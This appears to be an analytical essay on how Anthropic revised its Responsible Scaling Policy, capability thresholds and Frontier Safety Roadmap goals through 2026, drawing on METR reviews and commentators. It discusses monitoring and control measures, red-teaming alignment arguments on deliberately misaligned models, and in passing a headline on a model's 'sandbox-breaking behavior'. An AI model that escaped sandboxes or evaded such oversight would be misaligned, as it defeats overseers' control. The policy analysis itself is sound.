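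Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had been breaking its own policy before it changed the text. Anthropic says the policy requires the higher standard if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 precautionary because it had not established that the model needed the protections, but it could not rule this out either, so by its own description the policy required them. If its security at that point met only the new, narrower standard, the company would have been out of compliance until 14 May. Greenblatt asked why else it would have changed the standard.

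He had no direct evidence of a breach, and he listed several ways in which the company could have complied throughout:

- It may have used temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up. It could also have deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the policy changed.
- A late security assessment, perhaps one that the standard did not require, may have found a weakness, and the company may have covered it temporarily until the change.
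- It may not have decided that Opus 4 called for ASL-3 until after 14 May. Greenblatt hoped this was wrong, because postponing tests until a rule has changed would be worse than the original problem.

Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on carrying out the policy at the time, later recalled that staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover sophisticated insiders, and he believed the company probably met that lower standard even without some of its new controls. Version 2.2 therefore settled the disagreement in favour of the reading that Anthropic could satisfy. His account makes it more likely that the company would have missed the target on the stricter reading, but it also supports an innocent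 explanation, that the old text was unclear and the company had to choose a meaning before applying it.

Greenblatt accepted that an unbiased company could sometimes lower a standard at the last minute, because companies understand risks better as a decision approaches. He still objected to late changes because outsiders can put pressure on a company only if they have time to read and criticise a change before it matters. A short public comment period would have helped, but even version 3.4 lets Anthropic publish a new policy on the day it takes effect.

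Scope also mattered in a smaller part of the same standard, on security staffing. Anthropic had expected to need 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security. In May 2025, it reported that 5.2% worked in "security and security-adjacent roles" and counted this as meeting the commitment. Without the adjacent roles, the share might have been below 5%.

### Dropping the pause commitment

The first three changes affected particular tests, promises and attackers. Version 3.0 changed what Anthropic would do if it could not make a model safe enough. In 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces that wording in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic still described version 2.2 as a commitment "not to train or deploy models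 capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic listed the safeguards it thought the whole industry should adopt, but said it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

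The commitment had always been conditional. As Williams and Freund point out, the second version widened the first version's emergency waiver to cover any rival that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, while acknowledging the danger and pressing the US government to act. Version 3.0 replaced the strict default safeguards, which Anthropic could relax in response to competitors, with weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

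An appendix to the policy sets out two situations in which Anthropic would still delay development or release as needed. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** The company has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
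- **Competitors are careful.** The company has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

The old rule required Anthropic to show that its safeguards were adequate before it could continue. Under the new conditions, its duty to stop depends on evidence about other companies' models and safeguards, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. If the evidence is unclear, Anthropic has no obligation to delay, although it has stated in the policy since version 3.1 that it may do so anyway.

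Anthropic still commits to keep its ASL-3 safeguards or better ones, whatever others do. It mainly gave up commitments on future security. Williams and Freund note that protection against theft by states, roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, now appears only among the recommendations to industry. They also find that the new policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons and gives no reason for the change.

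In return, Anthropic added two kinds of document. Every three to six months, it will publish a risk report assessing the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. A Frontier Safety Roadmap will list public goals that the company describes as ambitious but not binding. Williams and Freund think these documents partly make up for the lost commitment, but they would have liked some firmer promises, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals.

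### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. His account of why he wanted the change is unusually direct evidence of how a target can affect the people who measure it. The old policy would have required Anthropic to protect a model against state-backed attackers if it declared that the model had crossed one of the next thresholds for weapons or AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well cross those thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something with much the same effect.

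He said this created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he had felt the pressure and wanted to be rid of it. Campbell's law predicts this kind of pressure.

His admission that the company was under pressure to understate danger is easier to rely on than his view that nobody gave in. An employee gains little from such an admission, although this one did support the change he was advocating. When he said nobody gave in, he was judging a process he was involved in. Outsiders have little to check that claim against, because Anthropic itself decided whether its models had crossed a threshold.

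Under his remedy, a bad result no longer forces a pause, so staff can report it more honestly, but the company then has to do less in response. A finding that a model is "highly capable" can still lead to delay in the two situations above, and it requires an outside review if Anthropic removes important information from the public risk report. There is therefore still an incentive to avoid that finding, though it is weaker than before.

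Williams and Freund first reacted "rather negatively" to the substance of version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They considered three options for Anthropic: keep the commitment and actually pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly. The second would have encouraged the company to argue that it contributed little to the risk even when this was false, and they preferred the third. Although they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, they concluded that the change made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding any transparency.

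Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change early was better than silently breaking the promise later, but he objects that people had relied on it. He quotes an Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, who had told a critic that the policy's conditions for pausing were "very clear". He also quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Mowshowitz argues that a company that drops a commitment for good reasons has still broken it, and that readers should now treat Anthropic's promises as statements of intent.

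These criticisms are compatible with Karnofsky's argument. He says Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression of a firm commitment. Drake Thomas, another employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks version 3.0 is an improvement and that staff showed poor judgement in how they described the early policy. The old rule may have been a bad one for Anthropic to follow alone, which would justify replacing it, but replacing it would not undo the advantage in recruitment and reputation that the company gained while people believed in the rule.

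### The threshold for novel weapons

Most of the changes since February 2026 have been smaller, and some made the policy stricter. Version 3.2, for example, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. But version 3.3 made a central capability threshold stricter in one way and looser in another.

In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. The weapons had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, a model has had to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main obstacle to developing such weapons, meaning that a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of a few hundred leading specialists. The damage now needs only to be comparable to that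 of COVID-19.

The first change makes the threshold harder to reach. A model that greatly helped a team of experts but could not replace the team's best specialist might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. The second change makes the threshold easier to reach by including less destructive weapons. Anthropic said only that the new text would "better track the threat model of concern". Readers would need Anthropic's assessment of the same model under both versions to know which change mattered more.

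### The five questions applied

The table gives the answers to the first four questions for the changes with most effect on whether Anthropic meets its targets.

| Change | Made before the result was known? | Made passing easier? | Disclosed, with reasons? | Old measure still reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every six months (2.0) | No, it followed late tests | Yes | Yes, but the log omits the late tests | No commitment to do so |
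| No advance definition of ASL-4 tests (2.1) | Before Opus 4's release, but after Anthropic foresaw a need for ASL-3 | Yes | Yes | No commitment to do so |
| More insiders excluded (2.2) | Unclear; eight days before release | Yes | Yes, but with no reason for the timing | No commitment to do so |
| No pause commitment (3.0) | Before Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the next thresholds, but after it foresaw trouble meeting them | Yes | Yes, at length | In part |
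| Novel-weapons threshold (3.3) | Unclear | Harder to cross in one respect, easier in another | Yes, in one clause | No commitment to do so |

The first column contains no clear "yes", largely because Anthropic anticipated problems. Thomas dates early discussion of something like version 3.0 to January 2025, and Karnofsky began to push for it in February. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 were released later and kept the old commitment, so anyone who relied on the policy in May 2025 was relying on a promise that people inside the company were already trying to replace. This long preparation is evidence against the idea that Anthropic rushed to escape a particular test result, but it also means that the company had doubts about the promise for a year before the public learned of them.

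Version 3.0 does best on the fourth question. The policy requires each risk report to discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the thresholds in its recommendations to industry and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching safeguards. Readers can therefore learn whether the company has fallen short of a standard it no longer promises to meet. This is close to parallel reporting, but Anthropic rewrote several of the old policy's thresholds when it moved them into the recommendations, and it can change them again.

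The board approved every change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. How independent that approval is depends partly on who chooses the directors. Obsolete noted in May 2025 that the Trust had been due to appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, yet the company's website listed only four directors in all. The Trust has no vote on amendments, but it must approve the choice of outside reviewers. Since version 3.0, it has also had a vote on some risk reports. Both the board and the Trust must approve a risk report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

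## The automated-research threshold, rewritten as models approached it

In October 2024, Anthropic introduced a capability threshold for AI that can automate AI research, and it has since rewritten the threshold four times. The company originally worried that such systems could bring advances faster than it could evaluate and address the new risks, according to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In November 2026, four months after the latest rewording, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

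### From a junior researcher to the whole research staff

The first wording covered systems that could "significantly advance AI development". Anthropic then changed it as follows:

| Version | Date | Test | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Lower level (AI R&D-4): fully automate entry-level AI research. Upper level: dramatically accelerate effective scaling | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 safeguards |
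| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A single category, automated research and development in key domains | The log gives none for this threshold |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or double the rate of AI progress expected without AI's help | To match the company's "underlying intent" better |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | As in 3.1, but the new rate must also be twice the fastest sustained rate achieved without much help from AI | To exclude cases where overall progress is steady or slowing |

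In 2025, a model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the role of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. By April 2026, the closest equivalent was a model that could replace the entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic conceded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) that it might be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter requirements, and the entry-level test had been a threshold of this kind.

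Anthropic called the April changes "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that some were substantive. It gave a more specific explanation in July. People had asked whether the threshold would be crossed if AI progress held steady or slowed, but would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because it wanted the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

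### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic relied on testing models with tasks before it tried to measure the pace of progress. By February 2026 its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer measure the full extent of its abilities. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under version 3.0, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" and said it hoped to develop new methods as the current ones saturated.

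The main evidence for that rating was an internal survey of 16 staff members, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools and supporting software, could be a drop-in replacement within three months for an "L4", an entry-level researcher at the company. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

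Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic contacted the five by direct message and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that an accurate summary would report fifteen people below 50% after follow-up and one who had not answered.

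Several features of the survey made a reassuring result more likely. Anthropic called it the "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that it was one of the company's main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out. The table containing the key question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, but the follow-up could correct only answers that overstated the risk. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

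METR considered the follow-up, the framing and the small sample minor problems. It was more concerned that the answer options could not distinguish sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance from sixteen who each saw a 1% chance. It also doubted that the respondents were calibrated, meaning that events they call 40% likely happen about 40% of the time. Its earlier randomised trials of how AI affects developers' productivity had left it sceptical of what people say about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical when people who had not used a model for long guessed the most it could achieve.

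The survey question also didn't quite match the conclusion. Anthropic had asked about replacing a junior researcher, which was the 2025 test, and used the answers in a report written under version 3.0. A model that can't replace one junior researcher presumably can't replace a whole team, but METR pointed out that AI could still greatly accelerate progress without completely replacing anyone. It might, for example, write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the direction of research.

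METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. For future surveys, it recommended more participants, neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not, and it made no redactions. METR also wrote a second version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer.

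### What counts as a doubling

The second route to the threshold, introduced in April 2026, replaces judgements about a model's skills with an estimate of how fast models are improving. Anthropic counts the rate as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. This is a demanding standard because gains in AI multiply. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would require an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

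The difference between the April and July wordings is easier to see in symbols. Let *r* be the rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects, *b* the rate it would expect now without significant help from AI, and *f* the fastest rate it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. The requirements are:

- Version 3.1: *r* ≥ 2*b*
- Version 3.4: *r* ≥ 2*b* and *r* ≥ 2*f*

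Suppose a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year, now rises by 12, and would rise by only 6 without AI. Version 3.1 counts this as a doubling, because 12 is twice 6. Under version 3.4, the index would have to rise by 20 points, twice its earlier rate. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for excluding this case, since AI is mostly offsetting a slowdown and the trend may continue. But the company would also depend on AI for half its progress, which someone assessing the risk might want to know.

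Both versions also require that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Version 3.1 required only that a continuing trend "could" lead to greater acceleration, while version 3.4 requires that this seem "likely". Both July changes make the threshold harder to cross.

The greatest difficulty is that nobody can observe *b*, the progress a company would have made without its own AI. In April 2026, Anthropic's index of benchmark results rose above its previous trend with Claude Mythos Preview. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people involved to confirm this. It called their accounts its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were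 sensitive. The interviews were also about help from earlier models, so they couldn't show how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up the next round of work.

The trend line is also disputed. Mythos Preview was larger than its predecessors, which would raise its scores. The writer Ramez Naam argued that it broke Anthropic's own trend mainly because the company had caught up with OpenAI, so the industry as a whole had not accelerated. Greenblatt questioned whether that analysis was meaningful, and Mowshowitz thought Claude models should be compared with earlier Claude models.

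Anthropic next applied the test in its August 2026 risk report, which covered its models up to 15 July, one week after the threshold's latest rewording. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company found acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

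METR reviewed that assessment with access to the unredacted report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. METR considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, which does not rule out 2 times. He also cites a later estimate of about 1.7 times from the system card for a Haiku model. Anthropic had still not declared the threshold met.

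### The mid-2026 evidence under each wording

Most of the wordings can be applied to the same evidence from the summer of 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that by August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's measured AI research and development. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight. The share had risen from below 1% in February, but Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area measured. The other main evidence is METR's factor of 1.97, taken in the table as relative to the fastest earlier pace that Anthropic had sustained without much help from AI.

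| Wording | Verdict on the mid-2026 evidence |
|---|---|
| 2.1, lower level: automate entry-level research | Not shown to be crossed, but hard to rule out |
| 2.1, upper level: dramatic acceleration | Depends on what "dramatic" means |
| 3.0, as applied to Opus 4.6: fully automate research in key domains | Not crossed |
| 3.1: replace all research staff, or double the rate expected without AI | Crossed if progress without AI would have slowed by at least 1.5% |
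| 3.4: also double the fastest earlier rate | Just short, unless Anthropic already expected a doubling |

The 2025 policy also required Anthropic to argue that its models were "sufficiently far" from a threshold, which would have been difficult for the lower level. Five of sixteen employees had not initially called a drop-in replacement unlikely, even though the model they were assessing was weaker than those Anthropic had by the summer. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives later scores for how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers: 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an internal system called Model 2. These scores don't establish full automation, but they make it harder to argue that the models were far from replacing a junior employee.

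The April and July wordings differ in their baseline. With progress at 1.97 times the earlier pace, even a slight slowdown in the underlying rate would have put Anthropic over the April threshold but left it 1.5% short of the July one. If human research had instead raised the underlying rate, as Anthropic believed it had in 2025, the factor would have been lower under both wordings. If that faster pace had lasted for three generations of models, it would have become the rate to double under version 3.4.

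A gap of 1.5% is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements, so nobody could tell by observation alone whether the threshold had been crossed. A forecast might have settled the question, because the word "expect" in both versions allows Anthropic to declare a crossing based on one. Outsiders would need the company's forecasts from July to know whether it should have declared a crossing then.

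Mowshowitz found the July wording "harder to parse but fine". His larger objection was to companies changing thresholds in response to a pending event, which he thought should require much stronger grounds. If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he expected Anthropic to modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the event.

### The November determination

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its assessment of the threshold changed between drafts of the prospectus. In the original filing of 26 October, the company warned investors that it might identify a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

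METR published its findings three days later, after examining the company's internal data for 11 weeks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average. METR doubts such self-reports, so the figure may be unreliable, but it also illustrates why Anthropic's policy distinguishes productivity from progress.

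Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR allowed for a wider range of 1.3 to 3 after considering other sources of error, and that its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thought none could explain why it had lasted. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration might still be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rate look better.

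These estimates do not necessarily amount to a doubling under the policy. If AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without it would have run at about 1.18 times the earlier rate, and the observed rate would be only 1.6 times that. A doubling would have required about 2.4 times the earlier rate. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, nevertheless read her colleagues' report and the policy as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

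Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic redacted it. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He said revealing what drove the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help others accelerate. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

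The determination came first, in a second amendment to the prospectus on 10 November. According to Zinner, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall pace of progress and "what we expect from future models", and not because of anything it had observed in current ones. The filing does not identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

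The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, was dated a day earlier. In it, the company said it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design had tested the underlying model before release.

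Zinner considers the two statements compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where Anthropic's research is heading. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes the statement about the single model. He argues that METR's estimate left Anthropic no grounds for confidence that the threshold had not been met, although he notes that the estimate applied to a later internal system, Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. The disagreement arises partly because the threshold is a rate of progress, which describes a company over a period of time. A developer could therefore truthfully report that each of its models fell short of the threshold while its overall pace exceeded it.

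The determination did not trigger an automatic pause. Anthropic lists several things it will do at this threshold:

- run ambitious research projects on protecting models from the best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and concerning behaviour;
- assess its models systematically for dangerous tendencies;
- become better at finding jailbreaks internally than the participants in its bug bounty programmes are collectively.

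It is less clear whether the November determination activated the rules on outside review and delay for "highly capable" models. Those rules depend on Anthropic concluding that a particular model has crossed the threshold, and the determination named no existing model. One of the commitments to delay also covers a model that the company "will imminently develop", so a forecast could trigger it, but only if Anthropic was clearly ahead of its competitors. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

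Anthropic admitted crossing the threshold, relying on a forecast when it could have argued that the measurements fell short. This goes against the simplest account of avoidance, in which a company keeps moving a threshold so that it never has to admit crossing it, and against Mowshowitz's expectation that Anthropic would modify the line. But the admission had less serious consequences than it once would have, because in February Anthropic had dropped the security requirement that Karnofsky thought it couldn't meet in time without something like a pause. The admission fits his prediction that removing this consequence would make honest reporting easier. It also fits a more cynical reading, in which the company waited until the admission would have little consequence. METR's estimate was already public by then, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks it knows about.

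The case for avoidance is stronger for the entry-level test, which Anthropic removed without publishing a later verdict under it. The removal spared the company few safeguards, because that level was tied to the ASL-3 security standard, which the company already applied. But a published verdict on whether Mythos Preview or Model 2 could do a junior researcher's job would have given outsiders a warning months before the prospectus.

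## Anthropic's dated safety goals and what happened to each

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, it also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding goals for reducing the risks from its models. Each goal has a target date, so outsiders can see what Anthropic does when it may miss a target. This is harder to see with a capability threshold.

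Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will make its departments cooperate on safety work that can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The company logs each change to the goals and the reasons for it, and archives the full earlier wording in *Previous goals* (2026).

In the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". Anthropic can still lower a goal because it would rather use the staff elsewhere, and outsiders will struggle to tell the two reasons apart. A team that cannot finish two projects on time has to choose between them, and can then truthfully say that it chose to prioritize one. None of the log's 12 entries up to 19 October 2026 describes a goal as missed or gives inability as a reason.

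### The twelve goals

Anthropic set eight goals in February 2026. In April it replaced the first goal with two that were more detailed, and in October it added two on policy. The third column of the table lists the elements of the metric that differ between the original wording and the final wording or reported result.

| Goal, in brief | Original target date | Elements changed | Status on 19 October 2026 |
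|---|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed by 2 April |
| Secure environment: list the components needed and analyse costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | Timing (moved to 30 September); scope (physical security left out); decision rule ("broadly achieved" counts) | Completed 30 September |
| Provable inference: build a prototype that proves which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Threshold (proof became "high assurance") | Completed 30 September |
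| Data retention: write an internal report, then set a new goal or announce that there will be none | 1 April 2026 for the report | None | Completed 5 May, with no new goal |
| Publish ambitious policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None logged | Completed as of 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Timing (the deadline for publishing updates runs from a later event) | Retired 19 October |
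| Find jailbreaks internally at least as well as all bug bounty participants | 1 January 2027 | Scope (the reported result omits chemical weapons) | Completed 6 October |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | None logged | Live |
| Keep and analyse records of all critical AI development ("eyes on everything") | 1 January 2027 | None logged | Live |
| Achieve a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Scope (widened to cover data centres and platform security) | Live |
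| Propose how governments can support embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | New goal | Live |
| Propose ways to target the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | New goal | Live |

Two of the five questions have much the same answer for every logged change. Anthropic disclosed each change and gave some explanation, but the approvers are unknown because no names appear in the log. The board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but that policy contains no such rule for the roadmap.

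### The postponed security project

Anthropic's moonshot projects explore unusual ways to protect its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. One was a small-scale prototype of the company's main workflows under extreme security, with isolated networks, tightly limited remote connections and matching physical controls. Phase 1 was an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 2 April, Anthropic set a 15 May deadline for this phase. On 5 May, it moved the deadline to 30 September.

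Anthropic gave two reasons. It wanted to move resources to its broader list of security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years.

The first reason is plausible, and it fits the roadmap's aims better than a move to commercial work would have. But the other goal's target date stayed at 1 July 2027, so outsiders cannot see what it gained. The second reason is weaker. Phase 1 was meant to show whether the project was worth pursuing. Anthropic had reserved the right to lower the project's priority depending on what Phase 1 found, but it did so before getting the findings.

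The main text of the May roadmap gave the deadlines for the two moonshot projects as 15 and 30 September. In July, Anthropic (2026) changed the first to 30 September. This appears to have been a correction rather than a second postponement, because the log entry for 5 May had already given 30 September, which supports Anthropic's explanation that 15 September was a typing error.

In October, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure the productivity loss, and listed the controls it would need. It had not focused on physical security, "in favor of other work". It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, so its doubts about such environments had apparently eased since May.

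How serious the omission is depends on what the deadline covered. Anthropic's description of the whole prototype included physical controls, but Phase 1 required only the inventory and the analysis. The company went beyond Phase 1 by building working environments. However, it reported work on costs and lead times without saying that it had finished the analysis.

Anthropic extended the deadline ten days before it passed, when it probably knew that it would be late. The extension added 138 days to the original 43, which made the goal much easier to meet. The archive preserves the old date, but the status line reads "Completed September 30, 2026", without the word "broadly". A change of priorities explains the delay reasonably well, but the status line doesn't show that Anthropic missed the first deadline.

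The second moonshot project's goal changed less. Anthropic had promised a prototype for "provably" linking a model's outputs to a specific set of weights, to detect tampering. It built a system that checks outputs during normal use and began signing all its internal model traffic, which exposed one harmless fault. It now calls the technique "inference verification", because it wants high assurance and thinks a formal proof is only one way to get it. Anthropic introduced this looser term in the same update in which it declared success, though a working system may well be more useful than a narrower one with a proof.

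### The retired alignment goal

Claude's Constitution is a public document in which Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants its Claude models to have. The goal attached to it had four main parts:

- keep the public text in step with the one used in training;
- check a representative sample of the data and rewards used after a model's main training for egregious conflicts with the text;
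- assess models' behaviour, partly through interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model;
- "thoroughly red-team" the company's arguments that its models are aligned, probably by testing its methods on deliberately misaligned models.

Anthropic changed the first part in July. It had promised to publish updates within 90 days of "relevant internal updates", but the 90 days now began when it deployed a model trained on the new text. For example, if the company revised the text on 1 March and deployed the first model trained on it on 1 June, the deadline would move from 30 May to 30 August. Anthropic called this a clarification. The old phrase was vague enough for that to be true, and there is a case for publishing a text when models trained on it come into use. But on the most natural reading of the old phrase, the new wording is easier to satisfy.

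The goal fell due on 1 October, and Anthropic retired it 18 days later. The company said it had kept the public text up to date and interpretability had become an important part of its assessments. It had tested its alignment arguments on misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended when drafting this goal". It had also run the check on training data, but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A recent repeat of the check also found nothing.

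A check that finds nothing is not necessarily redundant, so that result alone does not justify dropping it. The existing reviews may catch every serious conflict, or the new check may have the same blind spots. Anthropic had limited the check to problems that Claude could detect, which makes shared blind spots more likely if the other reviews also rely on Claude. The company could distinguish between these explanations by planting known faults in the sample and seeing which process finds them, but it mentions no such test in its update.

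Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic's other controls on training data were unreliable. Anthropic published a critique that one of its own models wrote of the draft of its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model wrote that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training data. These faults are a reason to want more checks on the data, though they are different from a conflict with the Constitution.

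Anthropic gave no reason for the shortfall in red-teaming. Of all the goals, this one came closest to the outcome the company said it would strive to avoid. The company said it retired the whole goal because it wanted more time to consider which goals are most effective for alignment.

The timing of the retirement was poor, since Anthropic already knew what it had and had not done. Calling the goal "retired" also let the company avoid saying whether it had achieved or missed it. The disclosure was good, however, and a reader can work out from it that Anthropic fell short on at least one part, and on a second if the check was meant to continue. Only the promise to update the public text within 90 days remains, in its July form. Alignment, one of the roadmap's four main areas, no longer has a goal with a target date, although the "eyes on everything" goal partly serves the same purpose.

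Retiring the goal may also have weakened the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the policy, Anthropic says it "will" systematically assess its models' alignment at the automated-research threshold, including by red-teaming its methods. But according to a footnote, this part of the policy only summarises commitments made elsewhere. If this commitment came from the roadmap, Anthropic may have removed its substance without amending the policy, which would have required the board's approval.

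### The data-retention goal

Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention" to protect sensitive information. Extending this to everyone would make misuse much harder to detect, so the company promised an internal report on how changes to its retention rules could improve its safeguards. Staff finished the report on 29 March, three days early. Anthropic then had about six weeks to publish a new goal or announce that it would not set one, and it announced the latter on 5 May.

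Anthropic said it had already begun a major project on data retention for certain future models, and that "other internal processes" would provide enough pressure to finish it. This is somewhat at odds with the purpose of the roadmap, which Anthropic created because it thought public goals would provide pressure that internal processes might not. The explanation may be true of a project that already has strong support from management, but the public can no longer see whether Anthropic met a deadline, and nobody outside the company can see what the internal report recommended.

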